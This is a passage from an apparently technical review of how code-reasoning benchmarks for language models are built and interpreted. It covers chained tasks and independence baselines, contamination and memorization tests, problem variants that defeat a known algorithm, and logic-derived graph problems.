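| Task | Model | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 86.5 | 78.6 | – |
| | Kimi-K3 | 82.0 | 61.5 | 43.5 | – |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5 | 17.5 | 6.5 | – |
| Proof completion | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0 | 69.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
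| | Kimi-K3 | 87.9 | 69.6 | 57.9 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Complexity analysis | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| | Kimi-K3 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 38.8 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Clone equivalence | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| | Kimi-K3 | 95.3 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 73.3 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 79.1 | 57.3 | 50.0 | 10.8 |

Some of the small model's collapse has little to do with reasoning about joined parts. In complexity analysis, nearly all its failures from N = 2 on are timeouts. On clone equivalence it scores 10.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it often ran out of tokens before answering, which counts as a wrong answer.

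### The independence baseline

As with the toy generator's chains, scores would fall with depth even if joining the parts added no difficulty. The chance of solving every part is the chance of solving the first, times the chance of solving the second given success on the first, and so on. If successes on the parts are independent, this equals the product of their separate success rates, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N. If every part also has the same success rate p, the product is p^N, the independence baseline.

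*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the two assumptions behind this rule. The model must solve each part as often inside the joined task as alone, and its successes within one run must be independent. The rule also applies only to single attempts. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two parts and gets two attempts, it solves each part at least once 75% of the time in separate tests, so the rule predicts about 56% (0.75 × 0.75) for the joined task. But the model has to get both parts right in the same attempt, and the chance of doing so at least once in two attempts is only about 44%.

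In proof completion, GPT-5.6 Sol solves 94% of single functions. If its success on each function were independent, it would solve 0.94² = 88% of pairs and 0.94³ = 83% of triples. It solved 69% and 35%, which under the same assumption correspond to success rates per function of 83% in pairs and 70% in triples. The next table shows the same comparison for three of the four kinds of task.

| Task | Model | N = 2, expected | N = 2, observed | N = 3, expected | N = 3, observed |
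|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 86.5 | 100.0 | 78.6 |
| | Kimi-K3 | 67.2 | 61.5 | 55.1 | 43.5 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 18.9 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Proof completion | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.4 | 69.0 | 83.1 | 35.0 |
| | Kimi-K3 | 77.3 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 57.9 |
| Complexity analysis | GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.3 | 65.0 | 32.6 | 57.5 |
| | Kimi-K3 | 40.7 | 60.0 | 26.0 | 48.8 |

In bug repair, the baseline nearly explains the small model's decline but not that of the two stronger models. In complexity analysis, both strong models do much better than the baseline. A model gives only one label for the whole chain in that task, so it can misjudge several parts and still pick the right label. Fang and colleagues say without qualification that the drop exceeds what independent failures predict, but this is wrong for complexity analysis.

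The formula p^N also treats all parts as equally hard. *R-Horizon* (2025), a test of chained problems mostly in mathematics, instead multiplies the pass rates of the particular problems in each chain. The difference matters when problems of similar difficulty are grouped together. Suppose both bugs in each pair come from the same repository, and a model fixes every bug in half of the repositories and none in the other half. Its p is 50%, so p² is 25%, but it will fix half of the pairs. CodeWalk's bug groups also come from single repositories, so the right baseline is probably higher than the table shows. Qwen3.5-9B's close match to the table's baseline may then be partly a coincidence, and Kimi-K3's shortfall is probably larger than it looks.

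*R-Horizon* found that reasoning models of 2025 fell well short of even the finer baseline on chained mathematics problems, and that their scores declined more steeply on joined LiveCodeBench problems. The models often stopped after answering only some of the questions.

A shortfall doesn't prove that the parts affect one another. Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, argue that a second problem in the same prompt acts as noise while the model solves the first, even if the two are unrelated. In their theory, the chance of solving both falls below the product of the separate chances by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the solutions. Their experiments with two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B supported this prediction. CodeWalk's joined tasks all have linked parts, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the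 shortfall would remain if the parts were unrelated.

### Interference between bug fixes

To find out how often joining itself causes a failure, Fang and colleagues counted interference errors, in which a model fixed every bug in a group separately but failed on the group. These errors made up 8% of Qwen3.5-9B's failures, 39% of Kimi-K3's and 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fang and colleagues conclude that for models that can fix the bugs individually, the main obstacle is joining them rather than the difficulty of any single bug.

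The rise from 8% to 100% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the share would rise with ability even if the bugs never interfered. A model that fixes every bug in the separate runs has an interference share of 100% by definition. Suppose a model has the same chance p of fixing any bug in any run. It would then have fixed both bugs in the separate runs for p² of the pairs it fails, and those failures would count as interference. That gives an expected share of 19% for Qwen3.5-9B, 67% for Kimi-K3 and 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The measured shares are no higher than these.

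GPT-5.6 Sol's raw scores are better evidence. The model fixed all 200 single bugs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, it should fix 97% of pairs and 96% of triples. It fixed 86.5% and 78.6%, so the joined task must be harder in some way.

The fixes share files by design, so one can get in the way of another, but this is only one possible reason for these failures. The prompt also doesn't describe the bugs or give their number. With three bugs, the agent has to work out which failing tests share a cause, which it doesn't have to do with one. It also has the same limits for three bugs as for one (100 turns, $1.50 and 25 minutes), and running out counts as a failure. Any of these problems can produce what the paper calls an interference error. Telling the agent how many bugs there are, or combining bugs from unrelated files, would help separate the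 causes.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents a description of each bug and had them fix related bugs one after another, usually three in a row. Seven models fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when correct fixes for the earlier bugs were already in place, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. For the third bug in a sequence, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 75.9% to 28.2%.

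An agent's own edits can therefore cause later failures even when it knows exactly what to fix. Where Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to one shared file, the usual cause was not a collision between edits but an earlier fix that left out something the next fix relied on. The agent had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much.

This damage also shows up much less in an all-or-nothing score like CodeWalk's. The agent fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when working from correct earlier fixes and in 17.0% when working from its own. An agent that fails on the first bug has already failed the chain, so any later failures that result don't lower its score further.

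### Limits on proofs and a bias in comparing programs

The reason joined problems interact is clearer in proof completion. A model may state a guarantee for the first function that is true but too weak for the second to rely on, so the proof of the chain fails even though each function looks fine alone. Many of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures fit this description. Of the failures in which Verus rejected the proof, 55% at N = 2 and 70% at N = 3 had errors both in the code that connects the functions and elsewhere.

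Here too, the limits stay the same at every depth. The model gets ten rounds to repair a rejected proof, whether it has to annotate one function or ten. Those failures all used up the ten rounds, and some of those attempts might have succeeded with more. The zeros at N = 10, where the baseline for GPT-5.6 Sol is still 54%, are therefore hard to interpret. Verus accepted 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's ten-function programs, but each left out required statements about what the functions do, so the model had proved something simpler than the task asked for.

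In clone equivalence, the overall scores don't show that the models increasingly answer "not equivalent" for equivalent programs as the programs get longer. At N = 1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3 both recognize 97.7% of equivalent pairs. At N = 10, GPT-5.6 Sol recognizes only 45.8% of equivalent pairs and Kimi-K3 51.3%, though they are right on 98.8% and 94.0% of the pairs that differ.

A single difference justifies answering "not equivalent", but answering "equivalent" requires checking every pair. A model that checked ten pairs independently at 97.7% accuracy each would accept 79% of the equivalent chains, far more than either model did. However, the 97.7% is based on one mistake in 43 tasks, and raising it to the tenth power magnifies any error in the estimate. If the true rate were 93%, the expected result would be 48%, close to what the models scored. The results clearly show a bias toward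 "not equivalent" at depth, but it could come from small errors adding up or from a growing reluctance to answer "equivalent".

Some of those answers may be correct, because tests can reveal a difference between two programs but cannot prove that there is none. A chain of ten supposedly equivalent pairs has ten chances to contain a difference the tests missed.

### Predicting failure from the reasoning

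Six months before CodeWalk, the same group used a simpler version of the method to study how reasoning models fail. In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) joined two or three problems from existing benchmarks by matching their input and output types. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both from 2025, on predicting outputs, filling gaps in code and translating programs.

Some scores beat the independence baseline. QwQ-32B predicted the output of 82.6% of single CRUXEval functions, which gives a baseline of 68% for two joined functions and 56% for three, but it scored 74.5% and 72.4%. One joined task suggests why. Its first function removes the first letter from "Makers of a Statement", and its second returns "space" if its input consists only of spaces and "no" otherwise. A model can get the first step badly wrong and still correctly answer "no". When later functions discard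 most of the information they receive, they hide earlier mistakes, which makes the task easier than its depth suggests.

When filling gaps in code, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 69.5% of single programs, 17.4% of pairs and 16.2% of triples. If it solved each program independently at the single-program rate, it would succeed on about 48% of pairs and 34% of triples. If the number of parts were the main problem, adding a third program should lower the success rate by more than 1.2 points. The sudden drop from one program to two may be due to new requirements in the prompt: the model has to return its answers in a structured format, and each program has to feed its output into the next.

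Fang and colleagues then tried to predict from a model's written reasoning whether its answer would be right. They cut the reasoning into segments and had another language model arrange these in a tree, according to whether each segment continues, contradicts or rephrases an earlier one. They trained a simple classifier only on single problems, using features such as the size of the tree, the length of the text and the variety of its vocabulary. Answers tended to be wrong when the reasoning was longer and more fragmented.

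The classifier was right up to 89% of the time, but on joined tasks it did little better than always guessing the more common outcome, and often worse. QwQ-32B failed on 91% of the triple gap-filling tasks, so always predicting failure would have been right 91% of the time, compared with 71% for the classifier. On single gap-filling problems, where QwQ-32B succeeded about half the time, the classifier was right 79% of the time, so the reasoning does carry some information about success, though this did not transfer well to deeper tasks.

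The researchers also had the models retry problems they had answered wrongly with unusual reasoning, this time advising them to think more concisely. DeepSeek-R1 then solved 16 of 20 single CRUXEval problems, but only 11 of 51 pairs and 10 of 66 triples. It would probably have solved some of these on a second try without the advice. The procedure also retried only answers already known to be wrong, and a user who needs the prediction would not know which answers those are.

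## Altering known problems by wording, small edits and new constraints

A generator can alter a published problem, and how to interpret a lower score depends on the change. If only the story changes, the old program still works, so a model that fails was probably relying on the wording. If one symbol in a program changes, the output is different but takes about the same work to trace. If a new constraint makes the old algorithm fail, the model has to find another, which may also be harder to write.

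### New settings for old problems

In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) treat a programming problem as an algorithm plus a setting. They keep the algorithm and have a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replace the setting. The model proposes a field such as banking or health care, gives each input a meaning in that field and rewrites the problem to match. It then compares the new and old versions to check that they describe the same task.

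One original problem is to write a function that splits a string into words at commas and spaces. In the new version, the programmer works on a recommendation system and has to split users' posts into words. The reference solution still applies. With 50 fields and 50 sets of meanings for each, every problem has 2,500 possible settings.

To test the method, the researchers deliberately contaminated three small models by training them on benchmark problems and solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems that two of these models solved within three attempts. All three attempts use the same text for the original wording, but each uses a different rewritten version for the new settings.

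| Model | Original wording | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, contaminated | 82 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, contaminated | 88 | 24 |

Contamination made both models look excellent on the original wording and slightly worse on the new settings. They had learned to produce particular programs in response to particular texts, and the new texts did not trigger those programs.

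The evidence is less direct for models whose training data are secret. Chen, Pusarla and Ray compared the two scores across a dozen such models and found that one rises linearly with the other. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better on the original wording than this trend predicts on both benchmarks, so its training data may include them.

Small drops are hard to interpret, though. The share of problems that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved within three attempts fell from 72% to 64%, but a manual check found that only about 95% of the rewritten problems were consistent with the originals. Faulty problems could therefore account for three or four of the eight points. The researchers also note that some rewritten problems contain so much extra detail that they could confuse a reader.

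Putting a known problem in a new setting exposes a model that recites memorized text. A model that remembers the algorithm can still pass, since it only has to notice that breaking up a post, for example, means splitting a string.

### Paraphrases and a memorization score

Lighter rewording may not even reveal that a model is reciting a memorized solution. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Memorize or Generalize?*, had GPT-4o alter 226 short Python problems in three ways: scrambling letters and capitals, paraphrasing the text, and changing the solution, then editing the question as little as possible to fit. One problem asks for the area of a rectangle from its two sides. In the version with a changed solution, the program gets the perimeter and one side instead.

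They combine the results in a memorization score,

M = ⅓ [(A − A₁) + (A − A₂) + (A − A₃)] + max(0, s_old − s_new),

where A is the accuracy on the original problems and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies on the scrambled, paraphrased and changed ones. The last term concerns only the programs that the model writes for the changed problems. It compares their structural similarity to the old solutions, s_old, with their similarity to the correct new ones, s_new, and counts only if they look more like the old.

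The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before and after training on the original problems.

| | Original | Scrambled | Paraphrased | Changed solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5 | 47.3 | 62.8 | 44.2 |
| After 20 passes through the problems | 82.3 | 73.9 | 81.4 | 42.9 |

Before training, the average loss is 10 points and the similarity term is zero, so M is 0.10. After training, M is 0.43. But scores on the paraphrased problems rose almost as much as scores on the originals, so a tester who only paraphrased the problems would have missed the memorization. *DyCodeEval*'s new settings share much less wording with the originals, which is probably why they worked better, although the two experiments also used different models and training.

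The similarity term is the most convincing part of the score. Training raised the similarity of the model's programs to the old solutions from 0.16 to 0.50, while their similarity to the new solutions stayed at 0.23. Harder problems could explain why the programs are wrong, but not why they became more similar to the old solutions.

The accuracy terms are less reliable. Scrambled text is hard to read, so a model can fail on it even if it has never seen the problem. The rectangle problem is similarly hard to interpret. Before the extra training, the model subtracted twice the known side from the perimeter but forgot to halve the result. For a perimeter of 14 and a side of 3, that gives an area of 24 instead of 12. Chen, Zhang and colleagues count this as memorization, but it looks more like a slip in algebra. Two versions of the model, trained on changed problems or on a mixture of old and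 changed ones, multiplied the perimeter by the side and got 42. Recall is a much better explanation of that error, because the original solution also multiplies the two inputs.

### Small edits and reversion

If an alteration changes the correct output, a model that still gives the original output may be recalling it. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the outputs of programs before and after one small edit. The edit replaces an arithmetic sign, a comparison, a logical word or a number, or swaps "continue" for "break" in a loop.

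Suppose a function sums a list by starting at zero and adding each item in turn. For [4, 7, 2], it returns 13. If the generator changes the plus to a minus, the function returns −13. A model that sees the edited function and still answers 13 has given the original program's output, which Yang and colleagues call reversion.

The generator tries every possible single edit and discards those that crash the program or leave its output unchanged. From the rest, it picks the edited program whose set of executed lines is most similar to the original's. This keeps the amount of tracing roughly the same.

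The researchers applied the edits to 112 familiar functions, such as binary search and sorting methods, which they had GPT-4o write. For comparison, they needed programs that no model was likely to have seen, so they built a generator of random list programs. It uses a small language of conditions, comparisons and basic list operations, such as taking one item, dropping the first item or applying an operation to every item. The generator combines these at random, nested four or five levels deep, and translates the result into Python. It discards programs that crash, always return the same output or contain pointless parts, such as a condition that compares something with itself. The final set has 100 programs of 4 to 24 lines.

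One of the programs takes two lists. If the first list starts with a number greater than 1, the program returns the last item of that list. Otherwise, it returns the second list without its first two items. For [3, 0, 5] and [1, 4, 2, 2] it returns [5], and for [1, 0, 5] and [1, 4, 2, 2] it returns [2, 2]. The program has no recognizable purpose, so a model can't guess the output from what such a program usually does.

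The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, plus the reversion rate on the edited familiar functions. The reversion rate excludes functions that return only true or false, because any wrong answer on those would count as a reversion.

| Model | Familiar, original | Familiar, edited | Reversion | Random, original | Random, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
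| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

DeepSeek-Coder-33B, from November 2023, lost 54 points on the familiar functions after they were edited, and it usually erred by giving the original function's output. The same kinds of edit made no difference on the random programs, so the loss comes from the model's familiarity with the originals and not from the edits making programs harder to trace in general.

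The two reasoning models, both from January 2025, hardly reverted, but they could still tell the versions apart. Although familiarity no longer affected o3-mini's accuracy, it still affected the model's choices when Yang and colleagues showed it both versions of a program and asked which one it was more confident about. It chose the original 97.4% of the time for familiar functions, but only 50.8% of the time for random programs.

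The experiment also suggests that testing a model only on code newer than its training data may not keep familiar material out of the test. After the edits, GPT-4o's score on solutions to LeetCode contest problems fell from 91.2% to 77.9% for solutions from before its training data ended, and from 89.4% to 79.6% for later ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that programmers keep using the same patterns, so even new code is partly familiar to a model.

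Since o3-mini gets almost everything right, the test can't measure further improvement. The near-perfect scores are also only for short runs, and on longer runs even GPT-5.6 Sol was far from perfect.

### Constraints that defeat the known algorithm

*AlgoBench* tests whether a model can choose an algorithm, which predicting an output never requires. It changes contest problems until the known solution gives wrong answers or runs out of time or memory. Its ten operators for altering problems produced 598 accepted variants from 300 published problems.

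The constraint-scaling operator raises the size limit until the old algorithm is too slow. The static-to-dynamic operator adds updates to the data between queries. Other operators change what the program has to optimize or output. For example, the program may have to minimize the maximum instead of the total, or return a solution instead of only its value.

One variant combines constraint scaling with the static-to-dynamic operator. The original problem consists of a list of up to 100,000 numbers and up to 100,000 queries, each for the sum of a consecutive stretch of the list. The standard solution uses prefix sums, or running totals. For the list [3, 1, 4, 1] they are [3, 4, 8, 9], and the sum of items 2 to 4 is the last total minus the first, 9 − 3 = 6. After one pass to compute the totals, each query takes a single subtraction, so the solution takes about 200,000 steps.

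The variant allows up to 200,000 numbers and 200,000 operations. Each operation either adds a number to every item in a stretch or finds the largest item in a stretch. Prefix sums no longer work, because subtracting them gives the sum of a stretch but not its maximum, and every addition puts some of the stored totals out of date. Going through the items one by one can take 200,000 steps per operation, so all the operations together can take 200,000 × 200,000 = 40 billion steps, or almost seven minutes at 100 million steps a second.

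The new reference solution uses a lazy segment tree, which stores the maximum of the whole list, of each half, of each quarter and so on down to single items. For [3, 1, 4, 1], the maximum of the whole list is 4 and those of the halves are 3 and 4. To add 10 to items 3 and 4, the program raises the second half's maximum to 14, records that the 10 still has to be passed down, and updates the overall maximum to 14. It doesn't change the two items yet. If the next query is about item 4 alone, the program only then passes the 10 down and gets 11.

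Repeatedly halving a list of 200,000 items gives about 18 levels of blocks, and each operation involves only a few blocks per level. The usual estimate for n items and Q operations is (n + Q) log₂ n steps. With 200,000 of each, that is 400,000 × 17.6, or about 7 million steps. Even if the true count is several times higher, the program finishes in under a second.

The greedy-trap operator adds a condition that makes a greedy algorithm fail. A greedy algorithm always makes the choice that looks best at that step. In one classic problem, the goal is to find the largest number of events that one person can attend without overlap, and the greedy solution keeps choosing the event that ends first. In the variant, each event has a type and the schedule may switch type at most k times. Suppose three events follow one another, with types A, B and A, and no switch is allowed. The greedy program chooses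 all three and breaks the rule, while the correct answer is the two A events. The new reference solution uses dynamic programming, which builds a table of the best results for smaller cases, in this case the best schedule for each number of switches used so far.

Lazy segment trees and dynamic programming are also textbook methods, so a model can solve these variants by recognizing that they need a different algorithm and recalling it. *AlgoBench* more often tests whether a model sticks to the first algorithm it recalls than whether it can work out a new one.

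### Scores on the altered problems

The table gives pass@1 in percent on the original problems and on the variants. The first two columns use a prompt that asks for code only. In the third, the model is told to work out the required running time and choose an algorithm before writing code. In the fourth, the prompt includes the original problem and its solution, with a warning not to copy the solution. The last two columns give what *AlgoBench* calls the TrapRate, the share of failed programs that reuse the original algorithm, for the code-only prompt and for the prompt that includes the original.

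| Model | Original, code only | Variant, code only | Variant, reasoning first | Variant, original shown | TrapRate, code only | TrapRate, original shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.3 | 44.3 | 81.8 | 63.6 | 18.2 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 50.0 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 19.7 | 18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.5 | 55.8 | 72.7 | 63.6 | 22.7 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 45.0 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 3.6 | 30.0 |
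| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0 | 72.7 | 63.6 | 54.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3 | 55.8 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 19.2 | 27.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.5 | 56.5 | 74.1 | 72.1 | 12.8 | 17.7 |

With the code-only prompt, the average of the first five models falls from 85.1% to 53.6%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which each attempted 52 problems, lose 33.3 points on average. By these figures, the newer models were no better at adapting.

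The figures for the older models are fairly uncertain. The paper describes these models as fully verified on only 11 problems, and in a second comparison, apparently on those 11, their average drop is 16.0 points instead of about 32. GPT-4o loses 27 points in the first comparison and none in the second. Even with 52 problems, a score near 55% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

The code-only prompt probably also makes the drop larger. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 14 and 18 points on the variants when they reasoned before writing code. Part of the original loss therefore came from having to choose an algorithm without written working, and that part is weak evidence of what the models can do when they are allowed to reason.

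Reusing the old algorithm is only one cause of failure. GPT-5.4's TrapRate, the share of failed programs that reuse the old algorithm, is about a fifth. A manual review of 400 failed GPT-4o programs found that 42.3% reused it, 21.8% were too slow and only 9.0% had ordinary coding errors. The paper doesn't explain why the reuse rate in this review is twice GPT-4o's TrapRate in the table.

Results from constraint scaling are easier to interpret, because the tester can change one number and leave the rest of the problem alone. *AlgoBench* raised the limit from 2,000 to 200,000 items, and scores dropped most between 10,000 and 50,000. A simple method that takes n² steps needs about one second at 10,000 items and 25 seconds at 50,000. The largest drop therefore comes where that method becomes too slow, and some of the models evidently kept using it.

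### Showing the model the original problem

The paper warns that retrieving the original problem can anchor a model to the wrong algorithm. With retrieval, the TrapRate rises for four of the seven models, most sharply for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 3.6% to 30.0%. But pass@1 on the variants also rises for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, so retrieving the original helped most of them overall.

The two findings are consistent because the TrapRate is a share of failures, and the number of failures also changes. GPT-5.4 fails on 44.2% of attempts without the original and 29.3% with it. Multiplying these rates by the TrapRates shows that it fails by reusing the old algorithm in 8.5% of all attempts without the original and 8.1% with it. The retrieved solution hardly affected this kind of failure but prevented many others. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of all attempts that fail this way also falls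 slightly, from 5.6% to 4.9%.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same calculation shows a real increase, from 2.0% to 10.9% of all attempts. Llama 3.3 70B rises from 0% to 4.1% but solves fewer problems overall. On the five problems whose wording differed most from the original, its score was 40 points lower when the original was provided, a difference of only two problems. Retrieval seems to harm some models, but the samples are too small to show which features of a model account for this.

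### Rule changes and fused problems in UniCode

*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses five operators that change a problem to very different degrees. It illustrates them with the longest increasing subsequence, the longest selection of items, kept in their original order, in which each is greater than the one before. In [2, 5, 5, 3, 7], one such subsequence is 2, 5, 7, which has length 3.

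The first operator changes only the story, turning the problem into one about the longest period of growth in stock prices. The second changes a rule by also allowing the chosen items to be equal, so the answer for the same list becomes 4 (2, 5, 5, 7). The third raises the size limit to 100,000 items. The usual method of comparing each item with all earlier ones then takes on the order of 10 billion steps, so the model has to switch to a method that takes fewer than 2 million.

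The last two operators combine ideas. One chains several algorithms, for example to find the longest selection that first rises and then falls. The other merges two problems into one. *UniCode*'s example merges a problem about choosing two separate periods of a king's reign with one about feeding travellers on a journey. In the merged problem, a chef recruits volunteers from two separate stretches of districts and then has to survive the journey with them.

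Zheng and colleagues made 132 new problems from older LiveCodeBench problems on which models had done well. Performance fell by 31.2% on average. Some models still did well when the story changed, but all did much worse when the underlying logic changed. Efficiency scaling was o4-mini's weakest area, with a 37% drop, and Gemma 3 27B solved only 1.3% of the chained problems.

*UniCode* also describes cases of "seed-problem regression", in which a model went back to the logic of the original problem. In one, the model recognized a familiar subtask about palindromes and used the usual parity count, but ignored the new constraints. These cases resemble reversion in the experiment with edited programs. However, they are case studies, and the paper's general breakdown of errors doesn't count them separately, so they don't show how much of the 31.2% is due to recall.

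In 2025 results from a separate leaderboard of generated problems, o4-mini at high effort led with 70.3%, followed by GPT-5 at medium effort with 67.7%. GPT-4o scored 15.4%. Two models wrote the problems, and o4-mini was one of them.

### Changing the solution first

The operators in *AlgoBench* and *UniCode* start with an idea for a new problem and then need a solution, while *BenchEvolver* starts with the solution. A language model changes the reference solution of an existing problem into a program that needs a substantially different algorithm, and must explain why the old solution would no longer be enough. It then writes a problem statement that fits the new program, which supplies the expected outputs for the tests.

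Writing the solution first means the generator always has a working program before it has a problem. A model that writes the statement first may produce a problem that is ambiguous or that it cannot solve. When GPT-5.4-mini was the writer, the solution-first method produced an acceptable harder version for 45 of 65 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 29 for a statement-first method.

The generator keeps a record of which changes succeeded and failed, and this record is given to the writer before its next attempt. An accepted task can become the starting point for a harder one. Six experienced contest programmers reviewed 100 such series of tasks and found 19 distinct kinds of algorithm in the originals and 30 in the new tasks.

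The researchers used this method to build LiveCodeBench-Plus, which has 64 new problems and 27 hard ones from LiveCodeBench. The table gives pass@1 in percent. The first column covers 43 hard LiveCodeBench problems, the second covers the 55 harder versions made from them, and the last covers LiveCodeBench-Plus.

| Model | Hard originals | Harder versions | LiveCodeBench-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1 | 62.3 | 62.6 |
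| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5 | 56.8 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8 | 49.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.4 | 58.6 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.0 | 43.2 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.7 | 21.7 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.7 | 23.2 | 27.5 |

LiveCodeBench-Plus separates models that are close together on the original benchmark. For example, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini are 15 points apart on the hard original problems and 24.5 points apart on the new benchmark. The GPT models ran at medium effort, and every model had at most ten minutes per answer, so some could probably score higher.

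The drop from the originals is poor evidence of memorization, because the generator kept only tasks that lowered the scores of a chosen set of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the harder versions in the second column and still solved only 56.8% of them. This could happen even if it had not memorized the originals, because inventing a program and then describing a problem it solves is easier than finding a program from a description.

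### Separating lost recall from added difficulty

Chen, Pusarla and Ray point out that when an altered problem is not equivalent to the original, a lower score may only mean that the new problem is harder. This applies to *AlgoBench*'s main example, where the solution changes from prefix sums, which take a few lines of code, to a lazy segment tree, which takes several dozen and has many chances for error. A model that had never seen either problem would also do worse on the altered one.

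One control is a new problem that needs a lazy segment tree but doesn't resemble any well-known problem. If a model solves it more often than the altered version of a known problem, the resemblance to the original is misleading the model. If the model does equally badly on both, the algorithm itself is the obstacle.

Another control is to apply the same alterations to published and unpublished problems. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 55% on the published problems and from 70% to 50% on the unpublished ones. Lost recall can't explain the 20-point drop on the unpublished problems, so it can explain only the other 15 points of the 35-point drop on the published ones. The random list programs of Yang and colleagues serve the same purpose, and the drop on them was close to zero.

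*AlgoBench* reports a gap between scores on original problems and on their variants, and the gap is larger for older problems. GPT-4o scored 82.4% on originals from 2020 and 63.8% on those from 2024, but almost the same on the variants (44.2% and 40.7%). The model can't have memorized the 2024 problems, which appeared after its training data ended, so the gap for those problems must come from the variants being harder or from habits the model learned on similar problems.

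The gap for 2020 is 15 points larger, which is a rough estimate of how much exposure to the original problems helped. If the 2020 originals were also easier, the estimate is probably an upper limit, because the gap would have been larger even without memorization.

*UniCode* uses a different partial control. Zheng and colleagues altered some of their new problems a second time, and scores fell only a further 7.9% on average. They argue that the first alteration removes the benefit of memorized solutions, so the second tests only reasoning. If both alterations add the same difficulty, about 8 of the 31 points come from difficulty and the rest from lost recall.

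But the first drop would be larger than the second even without memorization. The researchers chose the original problems because models did well on them, and some of those successes will have been lucky, so scores on a new set of equally hard problems would be lower anyway. The second drop also varies widely by model, from 2.6% for o4-mini to 19.4% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and was measured on only 68 problems.

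Testers can avoid much of this by choosing alterations that make the old program fail without making the task harder. For example, allowing equal items in the longest increasing subsequence changes only one comparison in the correct program. They can also test the change in both directions, using the strict version as the known problem in some pairs and the version with equal items in others. Any difference in difficulty between the two versions then cancels out, and a drop in performance that remains in both directions is much better evidence of recall.

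## Problems derived from a logic that guarantees a solution

Every altered contest problem starts from a problem that people have already published and solved. A generator could instead make up a new mathematical property and ask for a program that handles it, but most properties chosen this way have no known efficient solution. *FormulaOne* (Beniamini, Dor and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by writing each property in a formal logic. A theorem from 1990 guarantees that every property in this logic has a fast program on a certain kind of input, but the model still has to find that program.

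### Properties of sets in a graph

A graph consists of points, or vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. Two vertices are adjacent if an edge joins them. In a typical FormulaOne task, each vertex has a weight, and the weight of a set of vertices is the sum of its members' weights. The task names a property that a set may have, and the program must add up the weights of all the sets that have it. (It returns only the remainder after division by 1,000,000,007, because the totals can be huge.)

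One such property is independence, meaning that no edge joins two members of the set S, which can be written as "for every u and v in S, u and v are not adjacent". Monadic second-order logic builds formulas from two kinds of basic statement, that two vertices are adjacent and that a vertex belongs to a set, and combines them with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". The logic is second-order because "for every" and "there is" can refer to sets of vertices as well as single vertices, and monadic because they can't refer to anything more complicated, such as a way of pairing up vertices. The formula for connectedness has to refer to sets, because S is connected if, for every way of splitting it into two non-empty parts, some edge runs between the parts.

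Checking every set is hopeless except on tiny graphs. One of the tasks allows 94 vertices, which have about 2 × 10²⁸ subsets.

### A path of three vertices

In a graph of three vertices in a row, a–b–c, with weights 1, 2 and 3, the independent sets are the empty set, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c}. Their weights are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the answer is their sum, 10.

Dynamic programming gets the same answer without listing the sets. The program moves along the path and divides the independent sets so far into two groups, those that contain the latest vertex and those that don't. For each group, it stores only the number of sets and the sum of their weights.

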